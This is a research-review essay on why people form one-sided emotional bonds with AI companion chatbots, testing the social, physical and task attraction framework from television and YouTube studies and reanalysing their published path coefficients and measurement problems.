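# Social, physical and task attraction as a test for one-sided intimacy with AI companion chatbots

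## Parasocial relationships, interpersonal attraction and companion chatbots

A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond that a person forms with someone who does not know them, usually a figure on a screen such as a newsreader, a character in a series or a YouTuber. Researchers have written about these bonds since the 1950s. Some trace them to attraction, and distinguish between finding the figure likeable (social attraction), good-looking (physical attraction) and capable (task attraction). People now also form bonds with AI chatbots, and these look similar enough from the outside that the same three kinds of attraction might explain them.

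*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes one such bond, formed by a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts whom Tait calls Vera. In 2023 Vera began using AI for small jobs, such as counting the calories in her dogs' food or writing a little poem. She found Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, personable and intuitive. In November 2025 she told it that she loved it, and it said the same to her. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened." Her customised Claude is now called Teddy and has the biography of a 38-year-old woodworker with dark hair and a strong jaw. They communicate only in text.

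The details of Vera's attachment to Claude fit all three kinds of attraction. She first found it useful (task) and liked its manner early on (social). Later it was given a handsome body, described only in text (physical). Ryan Boyd, a computational social scientist whom Tait interviewed, points to the language chatbots use. They tend to be positive and easy to read, and their coherence lends them a certain authority. But some of the likely causes have little to do with Claude. Vera is unemployed and has an autoimmune disorder, her husband works a lot, and her friends and family live in another country. She described her options as talking to herself, to the dogs or to the chatbot. A single case is not enough to separate these causes, and Vera's own account, that "it just kind of happened," doesn't distinguish between them.

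### Closeness to a persona

In 1956, when television was still new, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl proposed the term "para-social relationship" for the "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). They had noticed that viewers felt close to hosts who were talking to a mass audience. They called the performer a persona, a term that now also covers fictional characters and can cover a chatbot's character, such as Teddy. Horton and Wohl considered the intimacy an illusion because the persona only appeared to reciprocate it.

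Hosts needed some skill to produce the illusion. Tilo Hartmann describes the technique, as Horton and Wohl understood it, in Forster's *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (2023). The host greets the viewer as an acquaintance, pauses long enough for an answer, guesses what it was and responds to that guess. The viewer has to play along, and when both do their part well, the viewer can feel that they are having a conversation even though the host has heard nothing. Some listeners went much further, responding with marriage proposals to *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which Jean King delivered monologues about her love life.

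Horton and Wohl regarded the proposals as an extreme. They thought it reasonable for lonely people to look for company in a persona, and saw something pathological only where the persona replaced a person's own social life. Agnieszka Piotrowska, a psychologist Tait interviewed, takes a similar view of people like Vera and warns against treating their relationships as an illness. Horton and Wohl also assumed that broadcasters knew how to encourage these bonds and did so to raise ratings and sell products, so the worry that a company might cultivate attachment for commercial reasons is about as old as the concept of parasocial relationships.

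Later researchers distinguished parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships. A parasocial interaction is the sense, during one viewing or session, of being in a two-way exchange with a persona. A parasocial relationship is the bond that builds up over repeated exposure and persists between sessions. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university reference page, illustrates both with a long-time viewer of the nightly news. The viewer talks back to the anchor on the screen, which is parasocial interaction. The viewer also misses the anchor when the anchor is on vacation and may grieve when the anchor retires, which are feelings that come from the parasocial relationship.

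Much of the older literature blurs parasocial interactions and parasocial relationships. Nicole Liebers and Holger Schramm, also writing in Forster's handbook, note that the field's most popular questionnaire, the 1985 PSI-Scale, appears to measure relationships better than interactions, despite having "interaction" in its name. The difference matters for chatbots because a feature might make one evening's conversation absorbing without creating the lasting bond that makes Vera's case interesting.

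### Three kinds of attraction

The division into social, physical and task attraction comes from a study in which students rated their classmates. Earlier psychologists had separated liking a person from respecting them, and a field experiment on dating had found that looks were by far the most important influence on how much people liked their dates. The communication researchers McCroskey and McCain tried to measure all of this with one instrument, which they published in 1974 in *The Measurement of Interpersonal Attraction*. They wrote thirty statements, ten for each presumed kind of attraction, and asked 215 undergraduates at Illinois State University to think of a classmate they knew and mark how far they agreed with each one. A factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, produced three groups that largely matched the three presumed kinds.

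Social attraction means finding someone likeable and similar enough to befriend. The statement most closely tied to it was "I think he (she) could be a friend of mine", and a negative one was "He (she) just wouldn't fit into my circle of friends".

Physical attraction means finding someone's appearance appealing. The leading statement used to measure it was "I think he (she) is quite handsome (pretty)". Others were about clothes and grooming, and none of the ten was about how a person sounds. This makes the measure hard to apply to chatbots, many of which have a voice but no face. Counting an appealing voice as physical attraction stretches the concept beyond what the 1974 study measured, though it seems natural to do so.

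Task attraction means finding someone able, credible and reliable at getting things done. The statements measuring it included "I have confidence in his (her) ability to get the job done" and the negatively worded "I couldn't get anything accomplished with him (her)".

McCroskey and McCain wrote "He (she) would be fun to work with" as a task statement, but students' answers to it correlated more strongly with social attraction (.56) than with task attraction (.15). Task attraction turned out to be a judgement about whether the work will get done, while enjoying the collaboration is closer to friendship. By this standard, a user who praises an assistant for being pleasant to work with is reporting social attraction, even if they use it only for work.

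The three groups together accounted for 49% of the variation in the students' answers, and the rest came from other things, including measurement noise. *Measures of Interpersonal Attraction*, a page on McCroskey's website, includes an 18-item form of the questionnaire with six statements for each type of attraction, which gives three separate scores between 6 and 30. The page warns users not to add the scores together, comparing this to adding apples, oranges and watermelons. A chatbot could score 28 for task attraction and 9 for social attraction, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

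The example person on that form is David Letterman, the American talk-show host, whom few respondents can have met. Researchers had used the scale to rate people on screen from the start. McCroskey and McCain mention a 1972 study of camera shots and television comedians and a 1973 study of student newscasters. Both found the same three groups of statements, though the statements in each group differed slightly for the comedians.

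Rubin and McHugh's *Development of parasocial interaction relationships* (1987) extended the study of parasocial relationships from attraction to attachment. It drew on uncertainty reduction theory, Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese's account of how strangers get acquainted. In that theory, talking to someone makes them more predictable, predictability encourages liking, and liking goes with intimacy. To adapt this to television, Rubin and McHugh replaced communication with hours spent watching a character, liking with social, physical and task attraction, and intimacy with relationship importance. Relationship importance is how much a person values time with the persona, including whether they prefer it to time with friends. The results suggested a path from social and task attraction, through parasocial interaction, to relationship importance.

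*The Development of Parasocial Relationships on YouTube* (Kurtin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 293 students and their favourite YouTubers. It dropped task attraction because the items measuring it failed a reliability check, and found that social and physical attraction played a role in parasocial relationships.

No single work contains a "parasocial attraction theory". The phrase is shorthand for a line of research in which McCroskey and McCain made the attraction scale, Rubin and McHugh applied it to television characters, and Kurtin, O'Brien, Roy and Dam applied it to YouTube. None of the three works is about chatbots, so any prediction about Claude or Replika is an extension that has to be derived and then checked. Liebers and Schramm concede in Forster's handbook that critics often call parasocial research undertheorized, and this line of research is a fair example.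 If a prediction about chatbots fails, it may be hard to tell whether the original idea or the extension was wrong.

### Companion chatbots and their users

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company designs, or that a person uses, for an ongoing social relationship. Replika and Character.AI are designed for companionship, but Vera, like most people who use AI this way, has a general-purpose assistant as her companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults matched to the UK census profile. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for 68%, against 5% for AI designed specifically for companionship, so a study of companion apps alone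 would miss most of the people concerned.

That third includes anyone who tried it once. Only 8% of the sample did it weekly and 4% daily, and those figures are probably a better guide to ongoing relationships. Younger people were more likely to report such use, and heavy AI users were far more likely to.

American figures from 2026 are similar in size. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on the survey, describes the 27% as people who go to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions, which sounds like a less strict criterion. Half of them said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. Some called the AI a friend or companion.

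TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots at all, up from 33% two years earlier. Together, the Elon and Pew figures suggest that about half of American chatbot users bring personal matters to them. *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, reports similar results from an American Psychological Association survey, in which 49% of AI users talk to it as they would to a friend and 47% use it for psychological support. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the agreement is only rough.

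The numbers can be higher among young people. 김 also reports a survey of 1,110 Generation Z jobseekers in Korea by the recruitment service Catch, in which 70% said they had confided in generative AI. When asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named friends, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% romantic partners. Jobseekers may have more worries than most people their age, and confiding in a chatbot is not the same as being attached to it, but an attachment like Vera's could begin under these conditions.

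### From describing an attachment to diagnosing it

The closeness in these cases is a one-sided intimacy, in the sense that only the human has feelings, needs or something to lose, though whether an AI system could have any of these is disputed. Boyd, in Tait's article, takes the common view that the sense of being seen "is all happening on the human side". Intimacy can be one-sided in this sense even when the chatbot replies. Teddy replies to everything Vera writes, which no newsreader ever did for a viewer, and how far a parasocial theory still applies is an open question.

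The more practical concept for chatbot makers is the design lever, a feature they can change that may alter attachment, such as warmth, voice or memory. A television host's glance into the camera was also a design lever, but a company can alter a chatbot's manner for millions of users at once and give different users different versions. The three attractions might help the company choose which lever to change. If people get too attached to a product mainly through social attraction, the maker could tone down its warmth and leave its competence alone.

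That reasoning holds only if changing an attraction changes the attachment, and a correlation cannot show that it does. People who are already fond of a persona may come to see it as better-looking and more capable than others do, in which case the attachment produces the attraction. Loneliness might also increase both attraction and attachment. Forster and two co-authors observe in the handbook that for decades researchers studied parasocial relationships only through surveys conducted at a single moment, which measure existing bonds but cannot show how they formed. The television and YouTube studies in this line of research have this weakness.

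A randomised experiment can give better evidence of cause, and it is much easier to run with chatbots than it was with television because the experimenter can change the persona. Kirk and colleagues ran one after their survey. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned participants to versions and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because assignment was random, greater attachment in the group given the warm version would be good evidence that the warmth caused it.

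Even such an experiment would test the effect of warmth more directly than it tests the theory. A warmer chatbot also talks more about itself and asks more about the user, and either behavior might create a bond without making the chatbot seem more suitable as a friend. To support the theory, an experiment must also measure social attraction and show that attachment rises when attraction does and not otherwise. The theory would predict that Vera would have become less attached to an equally competent but colder Claude, even with her husband at work and her friends abroad.

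## How attraction led to attachment in studies of television and YouTube

### From uncertainty to attachment

The prediction about a colder Claude depends on a chain of four variables. Exposure to a persona should lead to attraction, then to a parasocial relationship, and then to relationship importance. Rubin and McHugh adapted this chain from the uncertainty reduction theory of Berger and Calabrese (1975). Their derivation has a gap, which also appears in the YouTube data four decades later.

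The theory defines uncertainty as the "number of alternative ways in which each interactant might behave", according to *Uncertainty Reduction Theory*, a Montgomery College textbook chapter that takes the definition from the 1975 paper. Uncertainty is higher with a stranger at a party, who might do almost anything next, than with an old friend, who will probably do one of a few familiar things. Berger and Calabrese assumed that people find uncertainty unpleasant and talk to each other partly to reduce it.

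They wrote seven axioms, statements they assumed without proof. Each axiom linked uncertainty to a different variable, such as how much two people talk or how much they like each other. Those seven variables form 21 pairs, and the theory has one theorem for each pair about how the two variables should relate.

The first two links, from talking to lower uncertainty and from there to liking, are axioms 1 and 7. The link from liking to intimacy is a theorem. Another axiom tied low uncertainty to intimacy, so Berger and Calabrese reasoned that if low uncertainty goes with both liking and intimacy, liking and intimacy must go with each other. (Kurtin and colleagues call this "axiom 14", but with only seven axioms it has to be a theorem.)

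That reasoning holds if the links are exact, but not if they are loose tendencies, which are what psychologists usually find. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If two variables each correlate .5 with a third, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −.5 to 1. It must be positive only if the squares of the first two correlations add up to more than 1. If those two are equal, each has to exceed about .71. Few correlations in this field are that large, so the link from liking to intimacy has to be tested directly.

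Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin (2008), in *Parasocial relationships and self discrepancies*, describe how this happens for fans who watch a persona but don't talk to them. The persona becomes predictable over many hours of watching, and fans come to believe that they know and understand them. Only the viewer's uncertainty falls, because a newsreader knows no more about the viewer after ten years than on the first night. Predictability is supposed to explain how exposure leads to attraction, yet the television and YouTube models both link the two directly and include no measure of predictability.

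### Testing the chain

A path model is a diagram with an arrow from each presumed cause to its presumed effect. Each arrow has a number, an estimate of how much the effect differs between people who are one unit apart on the cause but alike on the effect's other causes. In a standardised model the unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, so the numbers can be compared across arrows. A standardised coefficient of .40 from social attraction to the parasocial relationship would mean that someone one standard deviation above average in social attraction is, other things equal, .40 standard deviations above average in attachment. An indirect effect is the product of the numbers along its route, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all routes, direct and indirect.

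The arrows a researcher leaves out also affect which correlations the diagram implies. If no arrow runs directly from attraction to importance, the whole connection between them has to pass through the parasocial relationship, which implies a particular correlation between the two. The software compares the implied correlations with those in the data, and the model's fit is how closely they match.

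In *Development of parasocial interaction relationships* (1987), respondents rated a favourite television character on McCroskey and McCain's attraction questionnaire. The article reports that physical attraction and exposure, unlike social and task attraction, were "not integral in the parasocial relationship development process" (quoted in Kurtin and colleagues).

The result for exposure is awkward because the chain starts with exposure. Viewers may learn most of what they need to know about a character in the first few episodes, so further hours add little. That would fit a sample of people rating their favourites. Derrick and colleagues still cite the 1987 study when they write that a relationship gains importance through repeated exposure, so the original chain seems to have remained in use despite this result.

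Later studies do find a connection between exposure and attachment. In *Tweens’ Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers*, time on YouTube predicted the strength of children's relationships with a favourite YouTuber (.37) after adjustment for age, sex and race. Kurtin and colleagues found a correlation of .27 among students, but their measure of exposure was crude. It combined hours a day on YouTube with how long the student had been watching videos there. The two answers barely correlated (.15), and neither question was about the favourite YouTuber. People who are fond of a YouTuber also have a reason to watch more YouTube, so we would expect exposure and attachment to correlate whichever came first.

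The 2018 study differs from the television study more on attraction than on exposure. Physical attraction predicted the parasocial relationship in 2018 but had not been integral to it in 1987. Kurtin and colleagues point out that YouTube is a visual medium that favours appearance, but so is television. The two studies used different samples and measures of attachment, either of which might explain the disagreement.

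Task attraction dropped out of the analysis. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a questionnaire's reliability, approaches 1 when answers to its statements rise and fall together, and researchers commonly want at least .70. Alpha was .70 for the social statements and .81 for the physical ones, but −.02 for the task statements, so answers to those six statements were essentially unrelated. One common cause is failing to reverse the scores of negatively worded statements, such as "The YouTube personality would be a poor problem solver", so that they cancel the positive ones. Careless answering can have the same effect. The average task score, 3.02 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, fits either explanation. Kurtin and colleagues suggest that credibility may matter less to audiences of amateur video, but the task measure is too unreliable to test this.

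They describe their study as a close replication and conclude that its results "overwhelmingly confirm" those of 1987, though they concede that the loss of task attraction is its major limitation. "Overwhelmingly" seems too strong, because only one of the three types of attraction was supported in both studies. Another gave conflicting results, and the replication did not test task attraction.

### Working through the YouTube numbers

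Kurtin and colleagues' first model fitted the data badly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was .66, when by convention it should exceed about .95. Adding a path from physical to social attraction and another from social attraction to importance raised the index to .99. However, they used data from the same 293 students to choose these paths and to test the revised model, so only a fresh sample could show whether it holds for other people.

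The correlations show why the first model, which had no direct arrow from attraction to importance, failed. Social attraction correlated .51 with the parasocial relationship, which correlated .45 with importance, so the model implied a correlation of about .51 × .45 = .23 between social attraction and importance. The observed correlation was −.09. For physical attraction, the model implied .18, but the observed correlation was .01. These data show the gap in Berger and Calabrese's theorem, because attraction correlated with attachment and attachment correlated with importance, but attraction did not correlate with importance.

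The published correlations are also enough to recalculate the arrows of the revised model. Two arrows lead to importance, one from social attraction and one from the parasocial relationship. For two causes, the standardised coefficient of the first is its correlation with the effect, minus the second cause's correlation with the effect times the correlation between the causes, all divided by one minus the square of that last correlation. For social attraction this gives

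(−.088 − .446 × .514) / (1 − .514²) = −.317 / .736 = −.43

and for the parasocial relationship

(.446 + .088 × .514) / .736 = .491 / .736 = .67.

The article reports the corresponding figures as −.60 and .93 and labels them "standardized", but they look like unstandardised coefficients, which are in points on the questionnaire scales. Multiplying a standardised coefficient by the standard deviation of the effect and dividing by that of the cause converts it into scale points. For social attraction, this gives −.43 × .87 / .63 = −.60, the published number. The same conversion gives the published numbers for the other arrows.

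| Arrow | Standardised, recalculated | Converted to scale points | Published as "standardized" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure → physical attraction | .24 | .17 | .17 |
| Exposure → social attraction | .13 | .09 | .10 |
| Physical → social attraction | .38 | .40 | .40 |
| Social attraction → parasocial relationship | .40 | .39 | .38 |
| Physical attraction → parasocial relationship | .21 | .22 | .20 |
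| Exposure → parasocial relationship | .14 | .10 | .11 |
| Social attraction → importance | −.43 | −.60 | −.60 |
| Parasocial relationship → importance | .67 | .95 | .93 |

The remaining differences are about .02 at most and probably come from rounding. The mislabelling matters little except for the last two arrows. Importance scores varied more than the others, so the published numbers for those arrows are about 40% too large as standardised effects. A coefficient of .93 would suggest that importance follows almost automatically from attachment, but with the standardised value of .67, other factors could also have a considerable effect.

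Physical attraction has a direct effect of .21 and an indirect effect, through social attraction, of .38 × .40 = .15. Its total effect is therefore .36, nearly as large as social attraction's .40. This total depends on Kurtin and colleagues' assumption that viewers notice looks first and come to like the person later. If liking someone instead makes them look better, physical attraction's total effect is only .21 and social attraction's rises to about .48. The two versions fit the data identically, but a maker deciding whether to change a chatbot's face or its manner would draw different conclusions from them.

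The negative arrow from social attraction to importance is harder to interpret. The raw correlation between them is close to zero because the direct contribution of −.43 nearly cancels the .34 (.67 × .51) that comes from the association between social attraction and the parasocial relationship. Among students with equally strong parasocial relationships, those who saw the YouTuber as a more likely friend put less value on the time they spent with the channel.

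These results don't show that likeability makes people care less. Several of the importance statements compare watching the channel with seeing friends ("I would rather watch my favorite YouTube personality's channel than visit with friends"), so someone who finds many people likeable may score lower simply because they have more friends to visit. The relationship and social attraction scales also overlap. One statement in the relationship scale is that the YouTuber "makes me feel comfortable, as if I am with friends", which is hard to tell apart from social attraction. Holding the relationship constant therefore removes much of what the social attraction scale measures, and what remains may not mean much. The overlap also inflates the correlation of .51 between the two scales by an unknown amount.

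A more mundane explanation is that some respondents agree with whatever they read. The relationship and importance statements quoted in the article are all worded positively, while the attraction questionnaire mixes positive and negative statements. People who agree with everything would score high on relationship and importance but near the middle on attraction, and enough of them would produce a negative path in the model.

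Few of these students put a YouTuber ahead of their friends. Although every student rated a favourite YouTuber, the average importance score was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leans toward disagreement.

### Other audiences and the question of competence

Kurtin, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Parasocial Relationships with Musicians*, repeated the test with 276 online workers and their favourite musicians. The last link in the chain failed again. The chain implies a correlation of about .20 between social attraction and importance, but the actual correlation was −.15. This time they kept task attraction in the model, although its reliability (alpha) was only .49. Even after they changed the model's paths, the CFI was .68, which they called acceptable although it falls short of the usual standards.

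A Malaysian survey of 307 young people, nearly all of them undergraduates, was more favourable to the chain. In *YouTubers and the Malaysian Youths*, Fong, Olmedo and Chang found that social attraction correlated .35 with importance, where the chain implies .28. Their task statements were highly consistent, with an alpha of .95, so task attraction is at least measurable for YouTubers. However, the reporting is careless. The article gives no path coefficients, and its table of favourite genres repeats percentages from the table on time spent online, so it would be unwise to use this survey to settle a disagreement with the American ones.

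The correlations from both surveys can be used to calculate a standardised coefficient for each type of attraction with the other two held constant. For the parasocial relationship with musicians, the coefficients are .27 for social attraction, .25 for physical attraction and −.10 for task attraction. For Malaysian viewers and YouTubers, they are .30, .20 and .20. The American YouTube study had .40 for social and .21 for physical attraction. Social attraction has the largest coefficient each time, and physical attraction is second or tied with task attraction. Task attraction has a negative coefficient for musicians and a positive one for YouTubers, but the negative value deserves little weight because the alpha was .49.

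Competence may play a different role in talk radio, since listeners often tune in to learn something. Rubin and Step studied these listeners in *Impact of Motivation, Attraction, and Parasocial Interaction on Talk Radio Listening* (2000), which Kurtin's team summarises in both of its articles. Task attraction predicted whether listeners went to a host for credible information. The summaries differ on what it did not predict, which was exposure according to the YouTube article and the development of a parasocial relationship according to the musicians article. In either case, listeners used a capable host as a source of information, but there is no clear sign that they grew attached for that reason.

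*What factors influence MOOC course completion?* found a similar split among students taking online courses. The teacher's attractiveness as a communicator (.38) and physical attractiveness (.34) predicted a stronger parasocial relationship with the teacher. Students who saw their teacher as knowledgeable had more thirst for knowledge (.27), but no stronger parasocial relationship (−.07, not distinguishable from zero).

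Other findings favour competence. According to Kurtin and colleagues, when Stever asked fans in the 1990s what drew them to a celebrity, they most often answered that the celebrity was the best at what they did. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024), a review of 281 studies, reports that Spangardt and colleagues (2016) found more intense parasocial interaction with radio presenters who seemed both sympathetic and competent. Both sets of findings would make sense if competence gives people a reason to keep coming back and something else turns the visits into a bond. None of these studies tested that sequence, but Vera's history would fit it, since she was counting calories with Claude long before she told it she loved it.

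Evidence for social attraction also comes from outside the path models. *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) combined the results of 120 studies from four decades of research. Parasocial relationships correlated strongly with things that help people form ordinary bonds, including homophily (the sense that the other person is like oneself), which is close to half of what social attraction means. The finding may also extend to non-human personas. In *When parasocial relationships meet food technology neophobia*, a survey about virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with social media accounts), social attractiveness had a coefficient of .30 with the parasocial relationship, about the same as for Malaysian viewers and their YouTubers.

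Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships. This suggests that people don't form these bonds mainly to make up for missing company, at least for conventional media figures. It also makes loneliness less likely to be a hidden cause of both attraction and attachment. However, the result is an average over many audiences, so loneliness could still matter a great deal for some people, perhaps including Vera.

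### Why the surveys cannot settle cause

A path model built on a one-time survey can't establish which variable influences the other, because the researcher chooses the direction of the arrows before the software estimates anything. As already discussed, the model's fit does little to show the direction of influence between the two attractions in the YouTube data, and the same is true of the arrow from social attraction to the relationship.

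Asking respondents about a favourite persona makes the problem worse, because they describe one they became attached to and leave out the likeable, good-looking ones they soon forgot. Those forgotten personas would be the best test of whether attraction is enough to produce a bond.

Using one questionnaire for everything also creates correlations of its own, because people who tend to give high or low marks do so on every scale. The virtual-influencer survey acknowledges this risk and reports a check in which a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation in the answers, below the usual threshold of 50%. This is weak reassurance, because the check can catch a bias that dominates the whole questionnaire but could miss a moderate one, which could still account for much of a coefficient of .30.

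Möri and Fahr (2023), in *Parasocial interactions with media characters*, relied less on viewers' own accounts. They tracked what people watched in everyday life, questioned them repeatedly, and had the characters' traits coded separately, so they could compare how similar viewers felt to a character with how similar they actually were. However, Schramm and colleagues found that surveys made up 59% of the studies published between 2016 and 2020, compared with 25% for experiments, and listed long-term effects among the major gaps in the research.

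*The developmental course of a parasocial relationship* (2020), a thesis at the University of New Brunswick, followed relationships from their beginning. Students took home a season of a television programme chosen by the researcher, so they could not pick an existing favourite. The analysis covered 80 students over four weeks of viewing and two weeks afterwards. Those who found the lead character more attractive and more like themselves had stronger relationships with the character, but there was no evidence that these relationships grew faster.

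We would not expect this if attraction steadily built attachment. But the relationships were already moderately strong after the first exposure and increased only slightly afterwards, so there was little growth for attraction to explain. Attraction may build attachment mainly in the first hour, or an early fondness may influence both sets of ratings. Only an experiment could distinguish between these possibilities.

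### Predictions for chatbots

If attraction also leads to attachment with chatbots, we can predict the effect of each feature a maker might change. The media studies support some of these predictions more strongly than others, and the predictions for looks and competence vary by study. The second column lists the type of attraction through which each feature should work.

| Feature the maker increases | Attraction it should raise | Predicted effect on attachment | Support from media studies |
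|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, similarity to the user, agreement | Social | A rise, probably the largest of the three | Consistent, though mostly from one-time surveys |
| Appeal of the voice, face or described body | Physical | A rise if YouTube is the guide, little or none if television is | Conflicting, and the questionnaire does not cover voice |
| Accuracy, reliability, usefulness | Task | A rise if television is the guide; radio and online courses suggest more use without a closer bond | Conflicting, with poor measurement in two studies |
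| Length and frequency of sessions | All three, through predictability | A rise | Mixed: no relation in 1987, positive correlations since |
| Consistency of character from one session to the next | Mainly social, through predictability | A rise | None direct, since neither path model measured predictability |

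## Measuring attraction and attachment to a machine

Testing these predictions requires measuring both people's attraction to a chatbot and their bond with it. McCroskey and McCain wrote their attraction statements about classmates, and some of the statements make little sense when applied to software. Researchers have reworded them in different ways, and have differed even more in which results of attraction they measured, from trusting a voice assistant to being unable to give up a chatbot.

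### Rewriting the statements

Most of the social attraction statements can be adapted to a chatbot by changing only the subject. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) had people read a conversation between "A", a user, and "B", a chatbot, and then rate statements such as "I think B could be a friend of mine". But someone who is very fond of a chatbot may reject that statement because they believe no machine can be a friend, and they will get the same low score as someone who finds the chatbot tiresome. Similarly, Vera could agree with the negative statement "He (she) just wouldn't fit into my circle of friends" simply because Teddy can't come to dinner, which would lower her social attraction score.

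The physical statements lose their meaning when the chatbot is text only, because nobody can truthfully say whether a system without a face is "quite handsome (pretty)". Respondents who can't answer will probably mark the midpoint, and six midpoints add up to 18 on the scale from 6 to 30. A chatbot with no appearance would then get the same score as one with an average appearance. Vera could answer, since Teddy has dark hair and a strong jaw, but she would be rating a written description.

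Researchers have applied "physical attraction" to machines by giving "physical" other meanings. Han and Yang (2018), in *Understanding adoption of intelligent personal assistants*, linked it to the design of the device and its interface. Malhotra, Saravanan and Shah (2024), in *Emotional banking with a digital avatar*, asked bank customers whether the bank's voice assistants had "extremely pleasant personalities", which sounds more like social attraction. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026), a questionnaire about romantic feelings for AI, asks about "external attractiveness" and gives voice as an example. A finding that physical attraction matters could therefore refer to a device's design, its personality or its voice.

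The love questionnaire also differs from the 1974 one in how it covers looks. Most of its statements on appearance are about how much looks matter to the respondent, and someone can care a lot about looks while finding a particular AI plain. Respondents who have never had a romantic relationship with an AI can answer by imagining one, but their answers can only show what they expect.

Task statements are the easiest to reword and may be the least informative. The version that Rehani and colleagues used includes "You could count on B getting the job done". People who find a chatbot useless tend to stop using it, so most regular users probably agree. The YouTube study lost its task scale because the answers were inconsistent, but with chatbots the answers could be consistent and nearly all the same. Scores that barely vary can't correlate much with anything. Suppose task attraction and attachment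 correlate .40 among everyone who has tried a chatbot, and that regular users' task scores spread only half as widely. If nothing else changes, the correlation among regular users is

.40 × .5 / √(1 − .40² + .40² × .5²) = .20 / .94 = .21.

A survey of regular users would understate the importance of competence by about half, because many people who doubted the chatbot's competence had already stopped using it.

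It is unclear how often this happens. The bank customers' answers to the task statements averaged about 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5, well short of unanimous agreement, though a bank's chatbot in 2023 was much less capable than a current assistant. It is also unclear which job people have in mind. Vera might think of counting calories, while someone who uses a companion app for comfort might think "the job" is to comfort them. A high task score from that person would be weak evidence that they admire the chatbot's problem-solving.

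### From voice assistants to chatbots

Han and Yang surveyed 304 American users of voice assistants like Siri and Alexa. Social, physical and task attraction all affected adoption, as did worries about security and privacy. Han and Yang emphasized task attraction and the parasocial relationship, and advised manufacturers to make assistants both "human-like" and "professional". However, they set out to explain users' intention to keep using the assistant, which people can have without feeling anything for it.

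Chen and Park (2021), in *How anthropomorphism affects trust in intelligent personal assistants*, surveyed 263 consumers about trust and about social and task attraction, but not physical attraction. Users who saw their assistant as more human-like reported more social and task attraction, and both were associated with greater trust. Social attraction was more strongly linked than task attraction even to cognitive trust, which rests on judging someone able and reliable. This is surprising because task attraction is nearly the same judgement. Perhaps people trust the abilities of an assistant they like, or perhaps a good general impression raised all their ratings.

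Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. Assistants at the time mostly handled short requests, so few people could have had a relationship like Vera's with one. People valued them for convenience. Ki, Cho and Lee (2020), in *Can an Intelligent Personal Assistant (IPA) be Your Friend?*, cite a 2019 survey in which 52% of respondents preferred an assistant to a website or another application because it was more convenient.

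Malhotra and colleagues measured all three kinds of attraction among 151 people in India who used chatbots and voice assistants for banking. Social and physical attraction had positive effects on the parasocial relationship, much as in the YouTube study. But the average answers to all 26 statements were between 3.68 and 3.87, so the respondents hardly distinguished between them. The statement that the bank's assistant "gives immense emotional support" appears to have the highest average, although the numbering in the article's tables doesn't quite match. Bank customers are unlikely to have been as sure of this as they were that the assistant could answer a question about their account. Many of them probably agreed with whatever they read, which would inflate the correlations between the scales.

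Two more recent studies applied parts of the attraction framework to language-model chatbots. *Modeling Student Loyalty in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a survey of university students, found that task attraction to ChatGPT was associated with satisfaction and loyalty. Its definition of task attraction includes using a system because it is "simply enjoyable", although enjoyment was associated with social attraction in the 1974 data. It defines loyalty as a long-term commitment to reusing a product, which a student might also have to an ordinary tool such as a calculator.

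Rehani and colleagues stayed closer to the original, with six social and six task statements. The 586 raters, in two separate samples, had read someone else's conversation, so they could form a first impression of the chatbot but not a bond with it. Their social and task ratings also followed nearly the same pattern. Both were higher when the chatbot seemed excited to talk (correlations of .28 for social and .34 for task attraction in one sample, .31 and .29 in the other) and lower when it seemed obsequious (−.20 and −.19, then −.27 and −.32). Ratings of the quality of its information were also related to both in a similar way.

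An excited manner might make a chatbot seem both friendlier and more able, or readers may have formed one overall impression and expressed it in every answer. The correlation between the social and task attraction scores would test this directly, but it is not in the article's main table. The students in 1974 distinguished likeable classmates from capable ones, but they were rating people they knew. People may need to know a chatbot for longer before they judge its likeability and ability separately.

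### Liking, attachment, dependence and use

Trust and loyalty are different from bonds, and questionnaires often mix several kinds of bond. The statements in the last column are illustrations, not items from a published scale.

| Outcome | What it means | Illustrative statement |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Finding the chatbot pleasant | "I enjoy talking to it." |
| Parasocial relationship | A lasting one-sided bond that continues between sessions | "I think of it as a friend even when I'm not using it." |
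| Attachment, in the psychological sense | Treating the chatbot as a source of safety | "I take more risks in life because I can always come back to it." |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot emotionally and being distressed without it | "I can't calm down unless I talk to it." |
| Intention to keep using | Planning to go on, for whatever reason | "I expect to be using it next month." |

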